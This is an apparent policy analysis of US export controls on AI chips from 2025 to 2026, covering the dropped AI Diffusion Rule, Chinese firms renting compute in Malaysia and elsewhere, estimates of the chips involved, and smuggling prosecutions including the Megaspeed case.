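| US cloud company | Possible with BIS's approval as an operator, if the company owned at least 857,000 H100-equivalents in total | No license |
| Malaysian company | Possible with BIS's approval as an operator; otherwise over the basic country cap | No license |
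| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed, with a presumption of denial |

The 7% limit is the main obstacle for the US company, which would need about 857,000 chips to put 60,000 in Malaysia. With fewer, it would have to build a smaller cluster there or apply for an ordinary license. The rule is unclear about whether the country cap would apply to that license. Under one paragraph, officials presume approval for any company based in the favored group, while another applies the cap to shipments to any country outside it.

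As an approved operator, the Malaysian company could have had 949.5 million TPP by the second quarter of 2025, enough for this cluster with three chips to spare. But it would have had to meet the security conditions, and Malaysia's government would probably have needed an arrangement with Washington. Without approval, the company could still have gone ahead if Malaysia had given the assurances that doubled the country's cap and other buyers hadn't used too much of it.

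After May 2025, neither the US nor the Malaysian company had to apply for anything, unless the Entity List or an end-use control applied.

Nothing in the surviving rules generally stopped the Malaysian company from renting all 60,000 chips to the Chinese company whose subsidiary couldn't buy them.

### Renting instead of buying

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. BIS (2009) answered that it wasn't, because the provider doesn't send the customer any "commodity, software, or technology". The customer sends data to a remote computer and gets the results back. The provider therefore didn't need a license and didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

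BIS also concluded that when a foreign customer takes the results abroad, the provider generally isn't the exporter, since the customer gets the main benefit. When a Chinese company trains an AI model on rented chips, the results include the model's weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models, including those trained abroad on controlled chips, but after May 2025 the company could take its model's weights home without a license.

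Under the 2009 opinion, a provider still needed a license to send the customer controlled software or technical instructions. An American provider also needed one if it knew that its service would directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS cautioned that its answer depended on the facts it had received, including that the provider couldn't see what its customers were running. The opinion may therefore not cover a company that builds a data center for one Chinese AI developer, since that company knows much more about its customer's work.

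BIS reaffirmed its reasoning five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned software that customers used on a US server without downloading it. BIS found that the software was not exported, even when the users were foreign governments that might have needed a license to receive the encryption it contained.

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from these opinions that US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a license. A Chinese company could therefore legally use any number of B200s in Malaysia or the United States, even though BIS would not have let it own one. The 60,000-chip cluster would be about 30 times larger than the one DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which had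 about 2,000 H800s, and its chips have faster links.

The end-use controls still applied, including those BIS highlighted in its May 2025 statement on AI training. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, it also made claims about whether earlier arrangements had been legal. Morrison Foerster called those claims "significant but contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions gave providers a good defense for serving most commercial customers.

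Enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule would have closed only part of this gap. Approved operators, and companies using the exception for favored countries, would have needed BIS's permission to train the largest closed models for Chinese customers. But approved operators could still have rented chips to those customers to run existing models or train smaller ones. It is unclear how the permission requirement would have applied to a Chinese developer that planned to publish its weights, because the rule did not control published models. Buyers using the small-order exception would not have had to promise anything about training.

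### Would a worldwide license have been worth it?

In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that it would push buyers toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They also objected to the burden on American companies. Steptoe reported that several allies in the rule's middle group, including Poland and Israel, were unhappy about their status.

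The diplomatic complaint was justified. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic cap as Malta, with about half a million. The rule also divided the European Union, with no clear security benefit, even though companies can otherwise move goods freely between member states. A German company could have bought 20,000 H100s under a license exception, while a Polish one would have needed a license or approval as an operator.

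The argument about Huawei is much weaker, at least for 2025 and 2026, because Huawei had few chips to sell abroad. SemiAnalysis expected it to ship 805,000 Ascend processors in 2025. That June, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress he estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year and that most or all would go to buyers in China. The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis was counting shipments, which could include processors containing dies that Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC.

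Even the higher estimate isn't very large in terms of computing power. Huawei's 910C can do about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. If every processor shipped in 2025 had been a 910C, the total would have been:

**805,000 × 12,500 = about 10 billion TPP, or 280,000 B200s**

The preliminary deal with the UAE involved 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Huawei's entire output would have met little more than half of that planned order, or about 14% on Kessler's estimate. Huawei also had plenty of customers at home, since companies applied to send 3.4 million American AI chips to China under the January 2026 rule.

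The Gulf states are a useful test because they still needed licenses. G42 and Humain both had to wait for approval, but neither gave up on Nvidia. Steptoe notes that the Biden administration had already used licensing to get G42 to reduce its partnerships with Chinese technology companies, the opposite of what the critics feared. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, then withdrew the statement. Huawei was clearly looking for foreign customers, but on a small scale.

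The critics could still be right about the longer term. If Huawei's output grows quickly, countries that have had trouble buying American chips might switch to Huawei's, and their developers would then learn its software. But BIS could have raised the country caps as that happened, and the rule already provided for yearly reviews of them after 2027.

American market share wasn't in much immediate danger either. TSMC's most advanced processes were reportedly sold out for years, so Nvidia could probably have sold any chips that the caps kept out of Malaysia to buyers in the United States. The caps would have hurt the cloud companies more, since they wanted to build where land and electricity were cheap, along with their foreign customers.

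Supporters of worldwide licensing worried mainly that chips would be diverted to China. Steptoe cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers could take up to 12,500 chips a year into China, and adds that the true number may be far higher. When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said that China had been exploiting loopholes "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

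The AI Diffusion Rule might not have done much to stop ordinary smuggling. Eight front companies, each ordering 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, could have obtained more than 12,500 chips without a license. They would have had to lie on their certificates, as smugglers already do to sellers. Steptoe reports that some former officials wanted to lower the exempt quantity to about 500 chips for this reason. The exception would at least have given BIS a record of who was buying, which it didn't have in Malaysia or Singapore after May 2025.

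The rule would have made more difference for large data centers. An operator with 60,000 chips would have had to account for them every six months, allow inspections and, if it came from outside the favored group, name its customers. BIS could then have noticed missing chips, or a Chinese company renting most of the cluster. Smugglers moving 12,500 chips a year, the 2023 estimate, would take almost five years to move as many chips as the Malaysian company could legally rent to one Chinese customer.

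The supporters therefore had the better argument about large clusters in countries with a real risk of diversion, and the critics had the better argument about most other places. BIS could have kept license requirements for a few countries when it dropped the rule. In May 2025, Jenner & Block said possible replacements included new controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots. BIS adopted something similar 18 months later, when it required licenses for five of the 130 countries and exempted American companies that met its reporting requirements.

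## How much computing power lay in the gap?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, companies probably sent AI chips with the computing power of 1.4 to 5 million H100s, without a license, to countries where the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted them. Chinese companies were using perhaps 300,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents in those countries, mostly rented. China itself had somewhere between 2 and 6 million. Nobody counted the unlicensed exports, so these figures combine good estimates of world chip sales with rough guesses about where the chips went.

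### World AI computing power

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' research and the data centers it can identify. Its data show that chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025 (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). To convert chips to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's top 8-bit speed by the H100's. For most chips, this gives nearly the same result as comparing their total processing performance (TPP).

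Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to work out each country's share of the world's AI computing power. Since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries combined have about 18%.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

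The 2025 total is too old to use directly for November 2026. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that world capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total was about 9.4 million H100-equivalents when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and 58 million when the new rule came out 18 months later. More recently, Epoch AI found that quarterly sales of computing power were growing more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at that rate in 2026, it reached about 45 million. Companies therefore bought between 36 and 48 million H100-equivalents while the non-enforcement policy lasted, about four times everything they had bought before.

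### From the world total to the gap

The table narrows that figure down. Each row starts from the one above it, except the last.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide, May 2025 to November 2026 | 36 million | 48 million |
| Outside the United States and China (18%) | 6.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Also outside the 18 favored partners | 1.9 million | 5.2 million |
| Also outside the countries that still needed a license | 1.4 million | 5.1 million |
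| Not owned by US companies | 0.4 million | 3.6 million |
| Used by Chinese companies in these countries, whoever owns the chips | 0.3 million | 1.4 million |

Epoch AI's headline shares don't show how the remaining 18% is divided. The favored partners probably have a large part of it, since they include Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Canada. The table assumes that 30% to 60% of that 18% went to other countries.

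Among the countries that still needed a license, the Gulf states matter most. The publicly known approvals for Microsoft, G42 and Humain total about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 350,000 if the Commerce Department was counting two-processor modules. Some of those chips may not have arrived, while the American cloud companies that BIS exempted in July 2026 may have sent additional ones. The table subtracts 500,000 in the low case and 100,000 in the high case.

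**US ownership.** This is the weakest step. The five big American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, but most of it is in the United States. In Malaysia or India they compete with local operators and cloud companies from Singapore and China. The table assumes that US companies own 70% of the chips in the low case and 30% in the high case, but there is little evidence for either figure.

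**Chinese use.** The last row is based on an estimate that Chinese companies have remote access to between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and on the assumption that between half and four-fifths of that is in the countries the gap covers. The row isn't a subset of the row above because Chinese companies also rent from American companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for example, uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

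Even the high figure of 5.1 million is about a tenth of what companies bought worldwide in those 18 months. Most AI chips went to the United States or its close partners, with or without the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule would have allowed some of the computing power in the gap. American cloud companies could have applied for approval as operators and kept building abroad within their percentage limits. SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much. Companies would have built more in the favored countries, and large American cloud companies would have run more of the data centers elsewhere.

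### Where would the country cap have mattered?

Chips below the control thresholds, such as the H20, would not have counted toward the country cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out.

One Malaysian project would have gone well past the cap. ByteDance arranged to use 36,000 B200s there through a cloud company called Aolani, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*. In H100-equivalents, that is:

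**36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 82,000**

If 82,000 H100-equivalents cost $2.5 billion, as the deal suggests, the whole country cap was worth about $1.5 billion. The next table converts investment plans into chips at that price, assuming that half of each cloud company's budget goes to AI hardware. The real share could be much lower, because these companies also pay for land, buildings and ordinary servers.

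| Country | Example | H100-equivalents | Would the cap have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ByteDance's deal with Aolani | 82,000 | Almost certainly |
| Thailand | $2.5 billion of servers for one Bangkok company | About 82,000 | Probably |
| India | Google's $15 billion AI hub | About 250,000 | Possibly |
| Brazil | Microsoft's $2.7 billion plan | About 44,000 | Probably not |
| Indonesia | Microsoft's $1.7 billion plan | About 28,000 | Probably not |
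| Singapore | No reliable figure | Unknown | Unclear |

The Google and Microsoft projects would not have counted toward the cap if BIS had approved the companies as operators. The amount of computing power in the gap for India, Brazil and Indonesia therefore depends on how many chips other buyers wanted.

The Thai servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The servers feature in a US smuggling case, so many may never have run in Thailand, but the cap would still have applied to the order.

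Malaysia's figures are in another class. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites Structure Research, which tracks data centers. Customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts of capacity in Johor by 2026, up from less than 0.4 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Some of that isn't built yet and some is for ordinary computing. But if only a quarter of it ran AI chips, at 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would be:

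**575 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = about 410,000 H100s**

That figure for one Malaysian state is eight times the country cap. Malaysia's government had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

Among the 130 countries where local buyers no longer needed a license, the cap would probably have mattered in Malaysia, Thailand, and perhaps India and Singapore. If the high estimate of 3.6 million chips outside American ownership is right, the list must be longer, because four countries could hold that many chips only if Malaysia had an enormous share. Israel, Switzerland and Poland would be the next candidates. In the other 120 or so countries, nobody was likely to want 50,000 H100s by 2027.

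### What Chinese companies rented

By 2025, Chinese AI companies commonly rented computing power from foreign data centers. Asia Times cites a *Wall Street Journal* story about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers to process it. Rental deals have since become much larger.

| Chinese customer | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents |
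|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia, through Aolani | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 |
| Alibaba and others | Southeast Asia, through Megaspeed | At least 136,000 Nvidia chips | Roughly 136,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand | GB300s | Unknown |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports the $1.2 billion Tencent deal. The step-by-step estimate excludes this deal because Japan is a favored partner. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had trained a model on a GB300 cluster in Thailand.

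Some of these figures are for planned hardware. When w.media reported on the ByteDance deal, Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the deal's value. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, had imported its chips by November 2025, according to Grunewald. But when Nvidia checked, it at first couldn't find about 50,000 of them, so they may not all have been available to rent. Megaspeed's chips had an average price of about $34,000, so the table counts each as roughly one H100.

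Three groups have tried to estimate the total:

| Estimate | Method | H100-equivalents rented |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower figure | Adds up reported deals | 670,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Simulates known projects and allows for undiscovered ones | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) |
| Institute for Progress | Forecasts China's access to computing power from all sources | 1 million in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 |
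| King, upper figure | Counts everything available to rent | 9 million |

King estimates that Chinese companies could have rented at most 9 million H100-equivalents. Of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million remain after excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips. The leading American AI developers use about 5 million of those, and adjustments for smaller buyers reduce the rest to 9 million. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

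That seems too low as a best guess, because it assumes that journalists have found nearly every large deal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* handles this better by giving a range for each known project and multiplying to allow for unreported deals. But the multiplier is a guess that greatly affects the result. ByteDance's Oracle cluster in Johor is the biggest uncertainty among the known projects. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

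The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reached about the same number for 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report on the institute's study. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because anyone estimating these rentals has to rely heavily on the same press reports.

The best estimate for Chinese rentals worldwide in 2026 is therefore about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk found that projects in Southeast Asia contributed the most. If about two-thirds of the total was in countries covered by the gap, those countries would account for around 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 times the basic cap for one country.

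Rentals were still growing when BIS changed the rules. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, Nvidia imposed a quota on its overseas cloud partners that required 51% of the business to be non-Chinese. The quota suggests that Chinese customers were more than a small minority.

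The US government does not seem to have known the total either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was only starting to map these rentals in August 2026, after Moonshot released a strong new model.

### What Chinese subsidiaries bought

There is much less evidence about the chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought for themselves during the dispute over the headquarters test. The only figure, "hundreds of thousands", comes from one unnamed source in the press.

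It isn't even clear what the source was counting. Tom's Hardware attributes the figure to the *South China Morning Post* and refers to chips in its headline but to servers in the article. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so this makes a big difference:

- **200,000 chips.** If they were all B200s, they would equal about 455,000 H100s.
- **200,000 servers.** With eight B200s each, they would equal about 3.6 million H100s.

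The second reading can't be right. It would account for every chip outside American ownership in these countries, even by the high estimate, and would mean Chinese companies had several times as much computing power abroad as anyone else has estimated. The first reading is possible but still looks high, because it would be almost half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all remote access, which already includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad.

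For the same reason, any purchases by subsidiaries should not be added to the rental estimates. Buying and renting are also hard to tell apart in practice. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which Grunewald says makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. If Alibaba had legally owned them, the seller would have needed a license.

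Chinese subsidiaries probably bought between almost none and 200,000 chips without licenses. No government has published evidence of such sales.

### Why the trade figures mislead

Nvidia reports sales by the location of the customer it bills. On that basis, Singapore's share of its revenue rose from about 15% in late 2023 to around 22%, according to 华尔街见闻. But more than 99% of the products billed there went somewhere else. Large companies often buy through a regional office and have the servers delivered directly to a data center in another country.

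The same article claims that big cloud companies distributed these chips to data centers across Southeast Asia, but most of the chips can't have gone there. Nvidia supplies well over half of the world's AI computing power, so 22% of its sales would be at least 11% of the world total. Southeast Asia would then have most of the 18% that Epoch AI finds outside the United States and China, leaving at most 7% for Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and everyone else.

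Customs records are better because they follow goods, but countries record trade differently. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipping the product. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. This is one reason China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

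The customs category for servers also includes ordinary ones without AI chips, but analysts can use the average price to tell them apart. Nanos and colleagues found that server shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server typically costs. This shows that many of the servers contained AI chips, but not how many or which ones.

Re-exports also complicate any estimate of how much computing power a country has. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the price ByteDance's deal implies, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded exports from its imports would count all of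 them as still in Malaysia, overstating its computing power by twice the country cap.

Malaysia's government can't use its own records to correct the figures. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in December 2026 that the authorities lacked proper records on chip customers in the country, so he had to ask Washington for the names, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

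### Compared with computing power inside China

ChinaTalk's estimate, from spring 2026, is the most detailed. It counts the chips that China obtained in each way:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips, mostly Huawei's | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| **Total inside China** | **1.82 million** |
| Remote access abroad | 1.03 million |
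| **Total available to China** | **2.84 million** |

On these figures, renting abroad increased the computing power available to Chinese companies by 56%. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from how much computing power China would need to train and run its AI models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing. The second writer admits that they could both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

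The Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million in October 2026, of which about 1 million was remote. That leaves 3.6 million inside China, twice ChinaTalk's figure. Growth between the two estimates probably explains some of the difference. If rentals stayed near 1 million while the total rose, they added only about 28% to the computing power inside China.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, but that 10% of it ended up in China. Nearly all of the difference comes from two groups of chips that the ownership figure leaves out. Smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei add another 1% on ChinaTalk's figures. If China still had 10% of the world total in November 2026, it would have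 4.5 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the Institute for Progress suggests.

The licensed H200s had added little by then. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China, fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Nvidia's sales figures imply. On that estimate, Megaspeed alone had imported more than three times as many Nvidia chips into Southeast Asia.

Counting H100-equivalents probably understates how useful the rented chips were. Many were Blackwells in large clusters with Nvidia's software and support, which China has trouble matching at home. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's large AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity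 of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

ChinaTalk, by contrast, argued that Chinese companies probably couldn't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That argument is weak because delay matters when chips in a cluster exchange results, and those chips are all in the same place. The engineers' distance from them hardly matters. People in the data center industry told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that many Chinese companies train models abroad and then run them at home, which is the opposite of what ChinaTalk's argument implies.

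However, the rented chips are spread over many data centers and owners, so no company could use all of them for one model. China also restricts sending some kinds of data abroad. A single large cluster, such as the one ByteDance arranged through Aolani, is still enough for serious work.

The United States would remain far ahead even if the gap stayed open. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects that the country will have about six times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. If Washington stopped remote access and smuggling and revoked the H200 licenses, the ratio would rise to 12. Those three sources would therefore supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress forecasts that rentals alone will supply nearly a third of that computing power by the end of 2027, or 2.8 million of 8.8 million H100-equivalents.

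## How well were the surviving controls enforced?

Smugglers had probably taken several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Chinese companies also lawfully rented computing power abroad, which is a separate problem. US prosecutors brought several smuggling cases, one of them very large. But BIS had little money for enforcement, and it relied on Nvidia and the server makers to check their own customers.

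### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated small orders through shell companies and large orders by working cloud companies that pass on some of the chips. It based the number of companies and the size of the orders on press reports.

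The most detailed estimate of 2026 is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends:

- **Diversion.** It added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, discounted them for errors and failed shipments, and scaled up the result on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave 530,000 H100-equivalents.
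- **Resale.** It multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, then added something for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

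These estimates support each other less than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for the resale side of its estimate. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ mostly over which chips smugglers took. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100.

Epoch AI's list of alleged cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up 89% of that total, and neither has been proved in court. If the missing Megaspeed chips never went to China, the total falls to 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility, but it is still a good reason to treat the 660,000 figure as rough.

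Counts based only on public records are much smaller. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its totals are a minimum.

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power, although they were a small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

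The controls still made restricted chips harder to get. Epoch AI notes that the chips could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they could easily get them elsewhere. Chinese demand also far exceeded what smugglers delivered, judging by the 3.4 million chips in the 2026 license applications. But smuggling roughly tripled by Epoch AI's central estimate, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because buyers turned to the black market after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025.

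### The prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged eleven people in four chip cases between November 2025 and October 2026. The alleged schemes were similar: a front company bought the hardware, false paperwork hid the real buyer, and the goods went through another country. Each export violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

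| Case | What prosecutors allege | Quantity | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Exports through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s; agents stopped another 50 H200s | Charges in November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | Exports of H100s and H200s under false labels | $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | Plea deal |
| Supermicro, a US server maker | Sales to a Southeast Asian company that passed servers on to China | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million of them forwarded | Arrest of a co-founder in March 2026 |
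| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers sent to China through Malaysia | $300 million of servers | Charges in October 2026 |

Dennis adds these up to about $974 million, a total that counts only the forwarded part of the Supermicro sales but includes Hao Global's failed shipments. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 of Hao Global's chips are believed to have reached China. At $34,000 each, the average price of Megaspeed's chips, they would be worth about $60 million, so well over half of Hao Global's $160 million in shipments may never have arrived.

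The Supermicro total of $510 million is probably too low. It covers only servers that moved in April and May 2025, and the indictment also alleges that the Southeast Asian company diverted most of what it bought. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted. The upper figure would be about 80,000 chips, several times as many as in any other US case.

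Dennis's list is incomplete. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second federal case from March 2026, involving about $170 million. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI lists that case as involving about 10,000 H100s.

Most of these schemes don't look very sophisticated. Grunewald points out that in most of them, a little-known company ordered and received far more AI chips than it had a clear use for. BIS had listed warning signs of that kind in May 2025. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

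### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, was reportedly Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with ties to state-backed investors, split off its overseas business, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was Megaspeed's managing director for its first eight months and described herself as its chief executive.

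Megaspeed bought chips worth at least $4.6 billion, some directly from Nvidia and others through the server maker Aivres. The rentals were generally legal as long as Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and the chips stayed outside China, but US investigators had doubts about both.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a government statement described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local officials, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police confirmed in October that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law, according to a CNBC story carried by Newsio.

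Later in 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia checked where the chips were. It found about 86,000 and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there.

In early November 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and had been in a relationship with Jensen Huang. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang says he was unfaithful as Nvidia opens Megaspeed inquiry* (2026) reported that he told Nvidia's staff on November 8 that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. The company's independent directors began an investigation, and Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported that he resigned four days later. The reported relationship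 was a national security matter because Alice Huang was an executive at a customer already under investigation over whether it had sent Nvidia's chips to China.

He was gone for 11 days. On November 23, Nvidia announced that its board, after hearing from senior US officials, had unanimously reinstated him and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The directors' investigation continues. Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

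The main allegations remain unproven:

| Allegation | Evidence for it | Reply or evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed smuggled chips into China | The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first count. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers | Megaspeed categorically denies it. Nvidia says it later identified nearly all the chips |
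| Megaspeed was really a Chinese company | Its origin in 7Road, directors mostly based in China, and an Alibaba loan secured on its Malaysian business | C4ADS concluded only that its owners "may have ties" to China |
| Nvidia interfered with the investigation | Its top lawyer contacted Commerce officials about the case, and the Justice Department took over afterward | The government's statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials |
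| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | The reported belief of US intelligence officials | Jensen Huang testified that he didn't believe she did, and that he gave her nothing confidential |

Alice Huang may also have been involved in a much larger trade. Two people who know her told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, Grunewald reports. That would be about half of all the chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered through 2025. It is unclear how many of the 240,000, if any, were Megaspeed's. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and that the press reports are "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). The company has hired outside lawyers for its own inquiry.

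In an October letter, Senator Cotton's office (2025) went further than the evidence by calling Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion". No court had found any diversion. In December, Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations, according to Crypto News Navigator.

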